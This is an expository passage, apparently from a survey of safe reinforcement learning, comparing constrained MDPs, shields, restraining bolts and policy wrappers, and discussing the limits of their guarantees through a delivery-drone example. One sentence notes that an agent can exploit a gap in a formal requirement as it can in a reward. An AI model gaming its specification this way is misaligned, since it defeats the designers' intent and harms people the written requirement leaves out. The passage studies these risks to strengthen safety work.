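| Method | What the designer needs | What she can guarantee | Return given up | Scale |
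|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for a constrained MDP | Transitions, rewards and costs | Average cost within the limit, with the best possible return | Only what the limit requires | One variable per state and action |
| Gradient updates with a final check | Transitions and a logical requirement | The checked policy meets the requirement | About 16% for the windy drone | Updates on 12 × 12 grids; checks on 50,000 states |
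| Constrained policy improvement | The same, and an acceptable first policy | A local optimum, if each change gets a full check | Can miss the best policy | Six states |
| Shield | A model of the danger, or a certified backup | No forbidden action while the shield runs | All of it, if no useful action is allowed | 12 × 12 grids in the experiment above |
| Ordered restraining bolts | Norms, their ranking and a way to detect violations | Fewest violations in order of rank, if learning is optimal | Possibly all of it | Small grids; Pac-Man without computed penalties |
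| Policy wrapper | A fallback that provably reaches the goal | The goal, as reliably as the fallback | Depends on how often the fallback acts | Four simulated control tasks |

The restraining bolts and the policy wrapper don't require the designer to write down transition probabilities, but the bolts' guarantee depends on the agent learning optimally, which nobody can confirm in a large task. The wrapper's guarantee requires a proof about the fallback, and engineers usually have to model the system to get one.

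### A proof about a model

The main objection to these methods is that a guarantee covers only the model and the requirement as written. The drone that mixes short routes and detours uses its whole allowance of 0.5 crossings per run. If the wind blows it off course on 15% of detours instead of 10%, it crosses the playground on about 53% of runs. When a limit lowers the achievable return, maximising return tends to push the policy up to that limit, where a small error in the model can make the policy exceed it. The designer can leave a margin, but to choose its size she has to know roughly how wrong the model might be.

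The requirement may also be wrong. A threshold of 0.75 lets the drone fly hazardous cargo over children on up to a quarter of its runs. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas say that the threshold should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk stakeholders accept. But even a well-chosen threshold for the playground doesn't protect the school next door if the formula omits the school. An agent can exploit such a gap in a formula, as it can in a reward.

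Defenders of these methods can reply that people can at least inspect the requirement and the model. Hospital staff can read "avoid the playground on at least three-quarters of runs" and object that it is too lax. They can't judge a penalty of 3 this way, because its effect depends on the wind, the penalty for each step and the reward for a delivery. People can also use test flights to check the wind estimate before training a new policy.

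Inspection gets harder as systems grow, because nobody can read through 50,000 states. The cart-and-pole model was also an approximation, built from recorded runs of a random policy. The requirement depends on knowing when the drone is over a playground, which an image-recognition system may have to detect in practice. Neufeld and colleagues concede that correct labels for every state would be a strong assumption in many real problems.

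A designer can also search for requirements that she forgot to write. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas noted in 2022 that a system may have thousands of obligations in their logic, many of them trivial, such as an obligation to start from the starting state. They built a tool that generates obligations, checks that the agent has them and learns from a person's feedback which kinds are worth showing. The tool could reveal an unintended consequence of the reward if the model includes the relevant events and the person recognises the problem.
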